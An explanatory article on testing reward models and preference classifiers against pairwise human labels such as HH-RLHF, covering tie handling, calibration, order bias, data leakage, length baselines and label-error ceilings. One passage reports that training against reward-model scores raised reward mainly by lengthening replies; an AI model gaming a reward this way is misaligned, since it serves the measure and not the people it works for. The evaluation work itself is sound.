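To test an outcome classifier on a preference dataset, a developer runs it on each prompt twice, once with the chosen reply and once with the rejected reply, and compares the two probabilities. The procedure is simple, but one researcher's first test on HH-RLHF overstated a model's accuracy by 30 points.

### Three measures of the same predictions

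Pair accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer, as does *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that rate research ideas. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts a tie as an error. The difference matters a great deal for a classifier that only answers yes or no, but hardly at all for a reward model whose scores run to several decimal places, because such a model almost never produces a tie.

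Another measure leaves the ties out and reports accuracy on the pairs where the two verdicts differ. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much leaving out ties can raise the figure. GPT-5 scored replies to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, so 66.5% of the comparisons were ties. Where neither GPT-5 nor the reference labels had a tie, they agreed 67.6% of the time. With ties counted as one half, agreement was 55.2%. The first figure measures how reliable the scores are when they separate two replies, while the second measures how well they would work for choosing a reply every time, with a coin toss to settle ties. A developer who reports only the first hides that the scores usually don't separate the replies.

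A model may be able to tell two replies apart even when it gives them the same score. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which of two replies was better, instead of scoring each reply separately, the share of ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and accuracy, with ties counted as one half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The separate scores were too coarse to capture much of this information. An outcome classifier has the same problem if the developer rounds its probabilities to yes or no before comparing them. For example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91 both become "yes", which loses the order of the replies.

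Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For pairs, the developer first has to turn two single-reply probabilities into one prediction about the choice. If the classifier's log-odds behave like Bradley-Terry scores, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = o(A) / (o(A) + o(B)), where o = p / (1 − p)

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to odds of 9 and 1.5, so the predicted chance that annotators choose the first reply is 9/10.5, or about 86%. The developer then sorts the predictions into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often annotators made the predicted choice. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half the predictions average 86% and are correct 62% of the time, and the other half average 55% and are correct 55% of the time, the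 error is 12 percentage points.

The calibration calculation has to include each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* specifies. If the chosen reply always comes first, the first reply wins every comparison in every bin, so even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 60% appears to be 40 points off. Adding the reversed pair, with a prediction of 40% and the opposite result, removes the problem.

Good calibration on pairs doesn't show that nine in ten replies with a score of 0.9 are acceptable, because HH-RLHF doesn't record whether any reply was acceptable. Calibration on pairs can also be poor even when the scores are accurate for single replies. For example, an honesty classifier's scores could match how often replies are honest, while predictions of people's choices based on those scores overstate the effect of honesty.

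Accuracy on single replies is also a poor guide to accuracy on pairs. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts get good replies from every model and others get bad ones. A classifier can do well on replies to many different prompts by recognising the easy prompts, but that doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same prompt.

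On HH-RLHF the effect is reversed. Every prompt there has one chosen and one rejected reply, so differences between prompts don't help predict the labels and only add noise when a classifier labels replies one at a time. This is probably another reason Galatolo and Beloucif's probes were 5 to 15 points better at comparing two replies than at labelling one.

### The score of a yes-or-no classifier

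For a classifier that only approves or disapproves, pair accuracy depends on just two numbers. Every pair falls into one of four groups:

- b is the share of pairs where the classifier approves only the chosen reply.
- c is the share where it approves only the rejected reply.
- d is the share where it approves both.
- e is the share where it approves neither.

The classifier earns a full point in the first group, nothing in the second and half a point in the other two. Because the four shares add up to 1, d + e equals 1 − b − c, and so:

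pair accuracy = b + (d + e)/2 = 1/2 + (b − c)/2

The share of chosen replies that the classifier approves, p_chosen, is b + d. The share of rejected replies it approves, p_rejected, is c + d. Subtracting one from the other removes d and leaves b − c, which gives:

pair accuracy = 1/2 + (p_chosen − p_rejected)/2

If a pair with two identical verdicts counts as half correct, a classifier that approves 80% of chosen replies and 60% of rejected ones has a pair accuracy of 60%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which replies belong to the same pair. Calculating accuracy on only the pairs where the verdicts differ does require it. That accuracy is b/(b + c), where b is the number of pairs in which the classifier approves only the chosen reply and c is the number in which it approves only the rejected one.

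The formula also limits what a lenient or strict classifier can score. A classifier separates a pair only when it approves exactly one of the two replies. If it approves 90% of all replies, the other 10% can belong to at most 20% of the pairs. Even if it gets all of those pairs right and ties on the rest, its pair accuracy is only 60%. In general, a classifier that approves a share m of all replies can score at most 1/2 plus the smaller of m and 1 − m, so only one that approves exactly half could reach 100%.

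### One value tested on data that mix several

Revel and colleagues published the approval rates needed to apply this formula to HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo read the chosen and rejected conversations in 160,800 pairs separately and answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the last reply in each. They had also tried ratings from 1 to 3, but the model didn't use the scale consistently. The table applies the formula to six of the questions. The last column gives the highest possible score for a classifier that approves the same share of all replies.

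| GPT-4 Turbo's label | Chosen replies | Rejected replies | Pair accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | 52.4% | 58.2% |
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 53.8% | 66.5% |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | 52.9% | 79.5% |
| A refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 54.8% |

A harmlessness classifier that reproduced GPT-4 Turbo's labels exactly would have a pair accuracy of only about 52.4% on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labels nearly 92% of all replies harmless, so in most pairs both replies are labeled harmless and the labels can't help to choose between them. In pairs where the labels differ, they could be right anywhere from 64% to 100% of the time, and the approval rates alone can't narrow this range. If ties counted as errors, as in *RewardUQ*, the same labels would score between 5%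 and 11%.

The mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF lowers the score further. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons are about helpfulness, and in most of those neither reply is likely to be harmful. A harmlessness classifier that chose correctly in 90% of the harmlessness pairs and guessed on the rest would score only about 61% overall. It could do worse than guessing on the helpfulness pairs if it favoured cautious replies that annotators found unhelpful. The overall score therefore depends mainly on the share of harmlessness pairs in the dataset. Reporting the two parts separately mostly solves this problem for harmlessness and helpfulness, but not for honesty, because HH-RLHF has no part in which annotators judged honesty alone.

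A score slightly above 50% also doesn't show which quality the classifier detects. The label for coherence (freedom from logical errors and contradictions) scores 53.8%, almost the same as the label for helpfulness. A classifier meant to detect helpfulness would therefore score about as well if it had learned to detect coherence instead. Determining which one it learned requires pairs in which one reply is coherent but unhelpful, or other data with a label for each quality.

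Combining values has limited benefit. Revel and colleagues also derived an overall choice from the labels, taking the more helpful reply and using harmlessness to break ties. The two replies had identical labels on both values in 73% of pairs, so pair accuracy would have been only 63.5% even if the combined labels had matched the annotator in all the remaining pairs.

These labels all come from one model, GPT-4 Turbo. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling with two smaller models on 1% of the data, the new labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness, agreed less on helpfulness, and in some cases did not correlate with them on eloquence. The harmlessness figures are therefore more likely than the eloquence figures to hold for another labeller.

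### How 95% became 65%

A continuous score avoids most ties, but the test can still go wrong in other ways. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study and explains what caused each wrong number. The study used the HH-RLHF preference data and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin left the model unchanged and trained small probes on its activations, averaged over the tokens of the text, to identify the reply that the annotator chose.

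| Reader | First version | Corrected | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that reads both replies together | 95.2% | 64.7% | The chosen reply always came first |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Test data contained mirror images of training data |
| Linear probe that labels one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% | Test replies had their partners in the training data |

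The evaluator, a network with 4.7 million parameters, returns a positive score if it favours the first reply and a negative score if it favours the second. Kirin trained it with the two replies in random order, but tested it with the chosen reply always first and counted every positive score as correct. Repeating that test in the corrected study gave an accuracy of 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the chosen reply always came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first.

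To remove this effect, Kirin scored every pair in both orders. Let s(A, B) be the score with A first. The content part, [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]/2, depends on the content of the replies, and the order part, [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]/2, is the bonus for coming first. Suppose the chosen reply scores +1.5 when it is first and the rejected reply scores +1.0 when it is first. The content part is then +0.25 and the order part is +1.25, so the chosen reply wins on content, but by much less than the bonus for coming first. Counting a pair as correct when the content part favors the chosen reply gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

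The first version of the study did check for order bias. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This shows that the evaluator responds to content, but the check couldn't detect the bias because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

The bias also produced a false story about training. The table shows the evaluator after each of its five passes through the training data.

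| Training pass | Chosen reply always first | Both orders | Average bonus for coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator improved slightly and then levelled off, and only the bonus for coming first rose and fell. Kirin had originally reported, incorrectly, that the evaluator peaked after the second pass and then collapsed, and had credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right time.

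After the second pass, the evaluator reaches 64.7% accuracy when its two scores are averaged, whereas putting each test pair in random order would have given 57.1%. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains reward models for generated images, explains the difference. When a model picks a different item after the two are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair contributes exactly 50% to the average accuracy, whatever the model detected in the content. Averaging the scores before deciding recovers the information about content.

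The same bias is common in language models asked to compare two texts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that they picked the reply shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the reply shown second in both orders in 4.2%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. An advantage of running a classifier on each reply separately is that it can't have this bias.

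The linear probes had a different problem, a leak between training and test data. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the chosen reply's to get a difference, Δ. The probe's data contained Δ with the label "first reply chosen" and −Δ with the label "second reply chosen". Kirin then divided these rows at random between training and test data, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term gives −Δ the opposite score to Δ, so if it has memorised the label for one, it also gets the other right. The test accuracy of 84.5% was therefore partly a measure of memorisation.

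For the probe that labels single replies, the same mistake pushed accuracy down to 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin had split the chosen and rejected replies independently, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so their activations are similar, but they have opposite labels. The probe learned to recognise particular conversations and gave the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. The first version of the study used this result as its main evidence that the language model represents preference only as a comparison between replies.

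The fix was to keep both members of each pair on the same side of the split, with 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. Accuracy was then 61.5% for the first probe and 54.9% for the second. A stricter test would split by conversation, because comparisons from the same conversation can still fall on opposite sides. A typical HH-RLHF conversation produced about four comparisons, and later ones repeat the text of earlier ones. This leak should be milder than the one from separating the members of a pair, because one comparison's label doesn't determine the next one's.

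Another useful test is to randomly swap the chosen and rejected labels within pairs before training. This leaves no real preference to learn, so the probe should score about 50% on pairs whose labels are also randomized. The mirrored rows would have raised that score well above 50% and exposed the leak.

Kirin's second version of the study fixed both of these errors but introduced one that made the result too low. The software that prepares text for a language model usually cuts off the end of any input that exceeds the model's length limit. In HH-RLHF, the two members of a pair differ only at the end. With a limit of 384 tokens, 615 of the 8,000 test pairs lost everything that distinguished their members, and another 34 had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave both members of each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the second version counted every such tie as an error.

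That version reported 56.5% accuracy for a probe that read the activations from all four loops. Accuracy was 61.5% on the 7,351 pairs with different inputs, and 60.6% overall when each tie counted as half a point. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead of the first also gave 60.6%. Restoring the missing text gave the probe different inputs to compare in the tied pairs, but it didn't raise overall accuracy above the figure with half points for ties.

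Averaging activations over the prompt and reply together can hide the difference between two replies, because the prompt is the same for both and often much longer. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the average activations of chosen and rejected replies were distinguishable only when they averaged over the reply alone.

The corrected accuracies are above chance, but they cover only one small family of language models. Kirin withdrew the earlier claim that the evaluator outperformed full reward models with accuracies of 72% to 75%. The corrected accuracies are close to the 57.7% to 61.5% that Galatolo and Beloucif's probes reached with other models and only 500 labelled pairs. If a small classifier that reads a frozen model scores far above this range on HH-RLHF, that is a reason to check for a leak.

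### Length and other simple rules

A classifier can also pass a sound test just by favoring longer replies. People often choose longer, more detailed replies, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen replies were generally longer in 14 widely used preference datasets. Reward models learn this pattern too. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that their scores were strongly correlated with length, and that on two of the datasets it studied, training against those scores raised the reward mainly by making replies longer.

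The simplest check is to score the rule "pick the longer reply" on the same pairs. This rule was right on 51.8% of Kirin's 8,000 test pairs. Picking the reply whose activations had the larger norm (overall size) was right 52.9% of the time, as was a small model that combined length and norm. The linear probe beat the combined model by 8.6 points. On the 8,552 pairs in the evaluator's test set, the longer-reply rule was right 52.9% of the time. In the first version of the study, Kirin looked at only 500 pairs and found the opposite, that rejected replies were longer on average.

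Other surface features are similarly weak predictors of the annotator's choice in HH-RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on that choice, and that refusals were not a strong factor. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same share of chosen and rejected replies, 4.8%, as refusals.

Length alone therefore can't account for an accuracy of 61.5% on HH-RLHF. This also makes it less likely that Galatolo and Beloucif's probe got most of its accuracy there from length, although its errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Length could still contribute, since a classifier might use it in only some kinds of conversation or combine it with other features.

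A stricter check is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen reply is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. In the data used by *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen reply was longer in 58% of pairs. Always choosing the longer reply would score about 58% overall, but 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A classifier that scores 65% overall might score 66% on the first group and 64% on the second, or 85% and 37%. In the second case, the classifier depends heavily on length, which the overall score does not show.

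### Whether preference belongs to one reply or to the comparison

Scoring replies separately assumes that each reply's quality doesn't depend on the alternative, which might not be true of human preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, separate scores can match at most two of the three choices. A model that reads both replies together can match all three.

Kirin's first version claimed that Ouro represents preference mainly as a comparison, because the probe trained on differences scored 84.5% and the probe trained on single replies scored 21.75%. The corrections removed that evidence. The two figures weren't comparable anyway, since one measured accuracy on pairs and the other on single replies. When the single-reply probe's scores were used to rank the two replies in each of the same pairs, the ranking was right 60.8% of the time. The probe trained on differences was right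 61.5% of the time, and the gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

No linear probe could settle the question. If w is the list of weights and h the activations, the probe trained on differences computes:

w · (h_chosen − h_rejected) = w · h_chosen − w · h_rejected

The right-hand side is a score for one reply minus a score for the other. A probe that takes the difference as its input therefore ranks pairs exactly as a probe with the same weights would if it scored each reply separately. The two probes can learn different weights because they are trained differently, but neither can represent a preference that separate scores for the two replies can't capture.

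Kirin trained two nonlinear networks. The first scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, giving f(A) − f(B). The second, g, takes both replies together, along with their difference and their product. Its final score is [g(A, B) − g(B, A)]/2, which cancels any advantage a reply gets from coming first. If the relation between the replies carries extra information that the second network can use, it should be more accurate than the first.

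The second network was right in 65.6% of pairs and the first in 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Before training either network, Kirin had decided to count the lead as real only if the whole interval was above zero, and to rule out a lead of more than one point only if the whole interval was below one. The result met neither condition, so it remains unresolved. Two secondary comparisons, one using all four loops and one using a variant of the model, gave leads of −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both ruled out a lead above one point. The networks were small, and their settings were at the edge of the range Kirin tried, so a different design might give a larger lead.

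On these data, reading the replies together improved accuracy by about a point at most, while replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear network that still scored each reply separately improved it by 3.3 points, about one of which came from a change in the input. GPT-5 improved much more in Landesberg's study when it compared replies directly. That result is compatible with the small gain here because GPT-5's single scores tied in most pairs, while Kirin's networks produce continuous scores that rarely tie.

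### Training on single replies and the order they produce

A related question is whether a model that will rank replies needs to learn from comparisons at all. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it doesn't. To pick the best of several replies, a developer only needs a model that puts them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. For any two replies, the learned score r̂ and the true quality r should satisfy:

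(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

Any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms, leaves the same reply first. Bradley-Terry training is also meant to get the probabilities right, which is a harder task than the developer needs to solve.

The alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on single replies, as Kirin and Galatolo and Beloucif did with their probes, and rank replies by its log-odds. The justification is that a classifier that labels both replies in a pair correctly must also order them correctly, so its error rate on pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected replies. If it mislabels 5% of each, it gets at most 10% of pairs wrong. This bound is useless when labels are noisy. Kirin's single-reply probe mislabelled 45.1% of replies, which puts the bound at 90% of pairs, but it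 got only 39% wrong.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that matches the annotators' labels closely enough will order most pairs correctly. If the model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, and annotators are reliable enough on all but a share κ of the pairs, the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of the pairs correctly. To guarantee that more than 50% of pairs are ordered correctly, the model has to match over 98.4% of the labels, even if κ is zero. At that level, annotators also have to pick the better reply about 97% of the time. Anthropic's own reward model matched 67% to 74% of the choices in HH-RLHF, depending on the batch, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a classifier tested there.

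Their experiments are more relevant but used artificial annotators. Another reward model labelled between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs of replies to HH-RLHF prompts, with errors deliberately added to the labels. The learned models then picked the best of 500 new replies, and the same reward model scored the picks without added errors. Across more than 12,000 runs, the performance of classifiers fell less than that of Bradley-Terry models as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

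Results with recorded labels are less favorable to classifiers trained on single replies. In Kirin's study, training on differences was 0.7 points better with activations from the last loop and 1.3 points better with activations from all four loops. Liu and colleagues' small network was 7 to 9 points more accurate when it learned from comparisons. Sun and colleagues make a good case that training on single replies is legitimate, but a developer with few labels should test both methods on held-out pairs.

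Sun and colleagues interpret the output of a classifier trained on chosen and rejected replies as the chance that a reply wins against a randomly selected opponent. This differs from the probability that the reply is acceptable. If every reply in the dataset were excellent, half would still be labeled rejected, and a typical reply would score about 0.5. A developer therefore needs labels on single replies to set a threshold for what to send to users.

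### A checklist for a sound pair test

1. Confirm which reply the dataset means by "chosen" and what question the annotators answered. Report pairs about different values separately.
2. Compare the classifier's probabilities before rounding them to yes or no. Report pair accuracy with ties counted as one half, the share of ties, and accuracy on the remaining pairs.
3. If a model reads both replies together, run it in both orders and average the scores before deciding which reply it favours.
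4. Keep both members of a pair, and preferably all comparisons from the same conversation, on the same side of the split. Count how many cross it.
5. Keep the end of each conversation when the text is too long, and count the pairs whose inputs are identical.
6. Score simple rules such as "pick the longer reply" on the same pairs, and report accuracy separately where the chosen reply is longer and where it is shorter.
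7. Repeat the training with randomly swapped labels. If the test score stays well above 50%, look for a leak.
8. Include both directions of every pair when measuring calibration, and use labels on single replies to check whether a score of 0.9 means that 90% of such replies are acceptable.

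## Label errors and the highest score they allow

A sound pair test still compares the classifier with a person's recorded choices, and some of those choices are mistakes. When an annotator clicks the wrong button, a classifier loses a point for ranking the pair correctly and gains one for ranking it wrongly. If such mistakes are common, even a perfect classifier gets a mediocre score.

### How wrong labels pull a score towards 50%

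Suppose that one reply in every pair really is better, and that the recorded choice is wrong in a share e of pairs. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the better reply the higher score. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators' mistakes, the two match in two situations:

- Both are right, in a(1 − e) of pairs.
- Both are wrong, in (1 − a)e of pairs. There are only two replies, so two wrong answers are the same answer.

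Adding these gives:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

A classifier that is right 80% of the time, tested on labels that are wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. A perfect classifier scores 1 − e, or 80%, which is the highest score these labels allow. If half the labels are wrong, every classifier scores 50%.

The same formula can describe the classifier's lead over guessing:

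observed accuracy − 1/2 = (a − 1/2)(1 − 2e)

With 20% of labels wrong, 1 − 2e is 0.6, so a lead of 30 points shrinks to 18. Every classifier's lead shrinks by the same factor, so a developer doesn't need to know e just to tell which of two classifiers is better.

To recover the true accuracy, the developer turns the formula round:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

This requires a value for e, but nobody has a set of correct answers for HH-RLHF to compare with the crowdworkers' choices. The division also magnifies uncertainty in the observed score. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a margin of error of two points becomes four.

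### What the 63% agreement rate implies

When the label error rate is unknown, researchers often use agreement between people instead. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same reply in about 63% of pairs, which they called poor by the standards of similar projects. This figure does not establish that no classifier can do better than 63% on HH-RLHF, although Galatolo and Beloucif describe their probes as close to that ceiling.

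But the ceiling depends on how often the crowdworkers were right, and the agreement rate also depends on how often the researchers were right. Let p be the researchers' accuracy and q the crowdworkers'. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This rearranges to (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1. For an agreement rate of 63%, the right-hand side is 0.26, and many combinations of p and q give that product. The table lists some of them, along with corrections to the observed score of 61.5% from Kirin's linear probe.

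| Researchers' accuracy | Crowdworkers' accuracy (the ceiling) | True accuracy behind a score of 61.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 85% |
| 80% | 72% | 77% |
| 75.5% | 75.5% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 68% |
| 63% | 100% | 61.5% |

The ceiling is 63% only in the first row, where the researchers never made a mistake. If the two groups were equally accurate, the ceiling is about 75.5% and the probe's true accuracy is about 72.5%. If the crowdworkers never made a mistake, the ceiling is 100% and the probe's score needs no correction. We can't tell which row is right from the agreement rate alone.

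Published reward models help narrow the range. On the roughly 320 pairs used to measure the 63%, Anthropic's reward model matched the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, so it beat the supposed cap. On larger test sets, the model trained on all three batches matched 67% to 74% of the recorded choices. Wang and colleagues' model, trained with borrowed comparisons, reached 75.1% on helpfulness and 75.8% on harmlessness. If mistakes are independent, a classifier can't be expected to score 74% against labels that are right less than 74% of the time, which rules out the first three rows for the base batch.

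However, the larger test sets may have had better labels than the 320 pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected that the small sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The 63% is also an estimate with sampling error.

In principle, adding a third labeller can show how accurate the first two are. Here the third is the reward model, which agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the researchers. If all three made independent mistakes, the crowdworkers would be more accurate than the researchers, and the ceiling would be above 75.5%. Suppose the model agreed with the crowdworkers on 70% of pairs and with the researchers on 64%. The crowdworkers would then be about 80.5% accurate and the researchers about 71%.

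The reward model is a poor third labeller, though, because it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices and may agree with them partly because it repeats their mistakes. A second group of people who judge the same pairs without seeing anyone else's answers would be better.

Labellers agreed more often in some other projects than in HH-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 73% for replies to general instructions and 76% for summaries. If the labellers within each project were equally accurate, the highest possible scores would be about 84% and 86%. The choices in HH-RLHF are therefore probably less reliable than those in the other two projects, although the tasks also differed.

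### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The formula treats every pair as equally likely to have a wrong label. In practice, both people and classifiers make more mistakes when two replies are close in quality. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model matched the crowdworkers more often as the gap between its scores for the two replies grew. Leaving out the weakest preferences probably removed some of the closest pairs from HH-RLHF, but many remain.

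The following invented example divides the pairs into two equal halves.

| Pairs | Wrong labels | Classifier's true accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear half | 5% | 90% | 86% |
| Close half | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| All pairs | 22.5% | 75% | 69% |

With the averages in the bottom row, the formula predicts an observed accuracy of about 64%, five points below the actual 69%. A developer who used the average error rate to correct the observed 69% would get 84.5%, nearly ten points above the true accuracy. The correction fails because it assumes that wrong labels cause many of the classifier's correct answers to be marked wrong, when most wrong labels are on pairs where the classifier is less accurate anyway.

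Close pairs also distort estimates based on agreement. Two annotators with the error rates in the table agree on about 71% of pairs. The equal-accuracy calculation then gives an accuracy of about 83%, but their real accuracy is 77.5%.

In an extreme case, 26% of pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest. Two annotators would then agree on 63% of pairs, and each would be right on 63%. If two groups of annotators are equally accurate, 63% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 63% to 75.5%. In the extreme case, a classifier could beat 63% only by luck, because it couldn't predict the guesses. Reward model results make this case unlikely for HH-RLHF as a whole.

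Systematic label errors cause a different problem. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies with links that did not work. Suppose the annotators and the classifier are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they match on 68% of pairs. If they are never wrong about the same pair, they match on 60%, and if they are always wrong about the same pairs, they match on 100%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% can therefore get any score from 60% to 100% on these labels.

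An honesty classifier trained on labels from careful fact-checkers might reject the broken links and score near the bottom of this range. A reward model trained on labels from the crowdworkers who labelled the test set might favour the links and score near the top without being more accurate than the classifier.

A classifier could even score above 1 − e, because that ceiling applies only when its mistakes are independent of the annotators'. A reward model's 75% on HH-RLHF shows that the crowdworkers' choices were predictable at least that often, but some of the choices it predicted may have been shared mistakes, which makes the score weaker evidence that the labels are correct.

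### Ceilings from panels of annotators

HH-RLHF records one choice per pair. With several choices per pair, researchers can estimate the highest score that label errors allow more directly, but the calculation is easy to get wrong.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare pictures from four image generators. Two groups of five designers judged the pictures on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The researchers then trained a small network to predict which picture most of the five designers preferred, and it was right 61.1% of the time.

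They compared this with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four (a leave-one-out estimate). But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it compares each designer with a majority of all five, including that designer. For a 3–2 vote, the formula gives 60%, because three of the five designers are in the majority.

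A real leave-one-out calculation removes each designer's vote in turn and compares it with the other four. In a 3–2 split, removing a majority vote leaves a 2–2 tie, so each of the three majority designers scores half a point. The two minority designers score zero because the other four votes favor the other picture 3–1. The average is 1.5/5, or 30%.

The table shows the calculation for every kind of vote. The last column shows the network also tested against four designers at a time, to make the comparison fair.

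| Vote | Share of pairs | Published formula | One designer against the other four | Network against all five | Network against four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 60.2% | 54.1% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 58.2% |

If five people label each pair by tossing a coin, they will on average split 5–0 on 1/16 of pairs, 4–1 on 5/16 and 3–2 on 10/16. The published formula gives them an accuracy of 68.75%, although one toss can't be predicted from another better than chance. The leave-one-out calculation gives the correct value, 50%.

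Zhu and colleagues concluded that their network was about 13 points below a single designer. When both are scored against the same target, the difference is only about two points. The network still picks the wrong picture in more than a third of the pairs on which all the designers agree, where any one designer matches the others every time. It makes up most of the difference on 3–2 votes, where the other four designers either disagree with the one being scored or are tied.

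The researchers give a second ceiling, 76.7%, for a model that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and guesses on 3–2 votes. However, the better picture wins more than half of 3–2 votes. If each designer picks the better picture with probability s, the chance of a 3–2 vote for it is proportional to s³(1 − s)², and the chance of a 3–2 vote against it is proportional to s²(1 − s)³. The better picture therefore wins a share s of these votes, which makes a 3–2 vote as reliable as a single designer's vote, because two votes on each side cancel out and one remains.

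A perfect classifier would match more than half of the 3–2 votes unless the designers were guessing. The trained network matched 60.2% of them. A model that did as well on those pairs and was always right on the others would score about 81.5%. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or wrong labels, but their own results suggest that a model could exceed 78% without either problem.

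*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also reported a ceiling and used it to correct its score. The researchers built an automatic score for travel itineraries at Trip.com, a travel company. They asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Each expert could pick either itinerary or say that neither was satisfactory. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time, and the automatic score matched the majority's choice in 60.29% of pairs.

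With three possible answers, two experts who are both wrong may still disagree. If each expert is right with probability r and chooses equally between the two wrong answers otherwise, the formula becomes:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/2

An agreement rate of 71.69% gives an r of 83.9%, which Qu and colleagues treat as the ceiling of human reliability. They used this value to correct the automatic score from 60.29% to 68.9%, which is about 82% of the ceiling. They also checked the assumption behind this value, a useful step that most corrections omit. The model implies that all three experts should agree on about 59% of pairs, and the experts actually agreed on 59.0%.

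Even if the error model fits the experts well, the correction is probably too large. First, the researchers compared the score with the majority vote of three experts but corrected the result using the accuracy of a single expert. A majority is more reliable because the other two experts usually outvote one expert's mistake. Second, they counted only pairs in which one itinerary had won, so each pair had two possible answers, not three. Random guessing would have matched the majority 50% of the time, and the published correction would have raised this to 55%.

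If the calculation allows only two answers, one expert's accuracy is about 83% and the majority's is about 92%, which gives a corrected score of about 62%. This figure is rough because the agreement rate includes answers of "neither", but it is much closer to the original 60.29% than to 68.9%.

A few votes on a pair often don't show how divided people are about it, but both projects treated them as if they did. Suppose 70% of all annotators would prefer reply A. The best any classifier can do is pick A, which matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time. But three randomly chosen annotators will all agree on 37% of such pairs, which then look as if nobody would disagree. The majority's average share of the votes is 79%, so a ceiling based on it would be nine percentage points too high.

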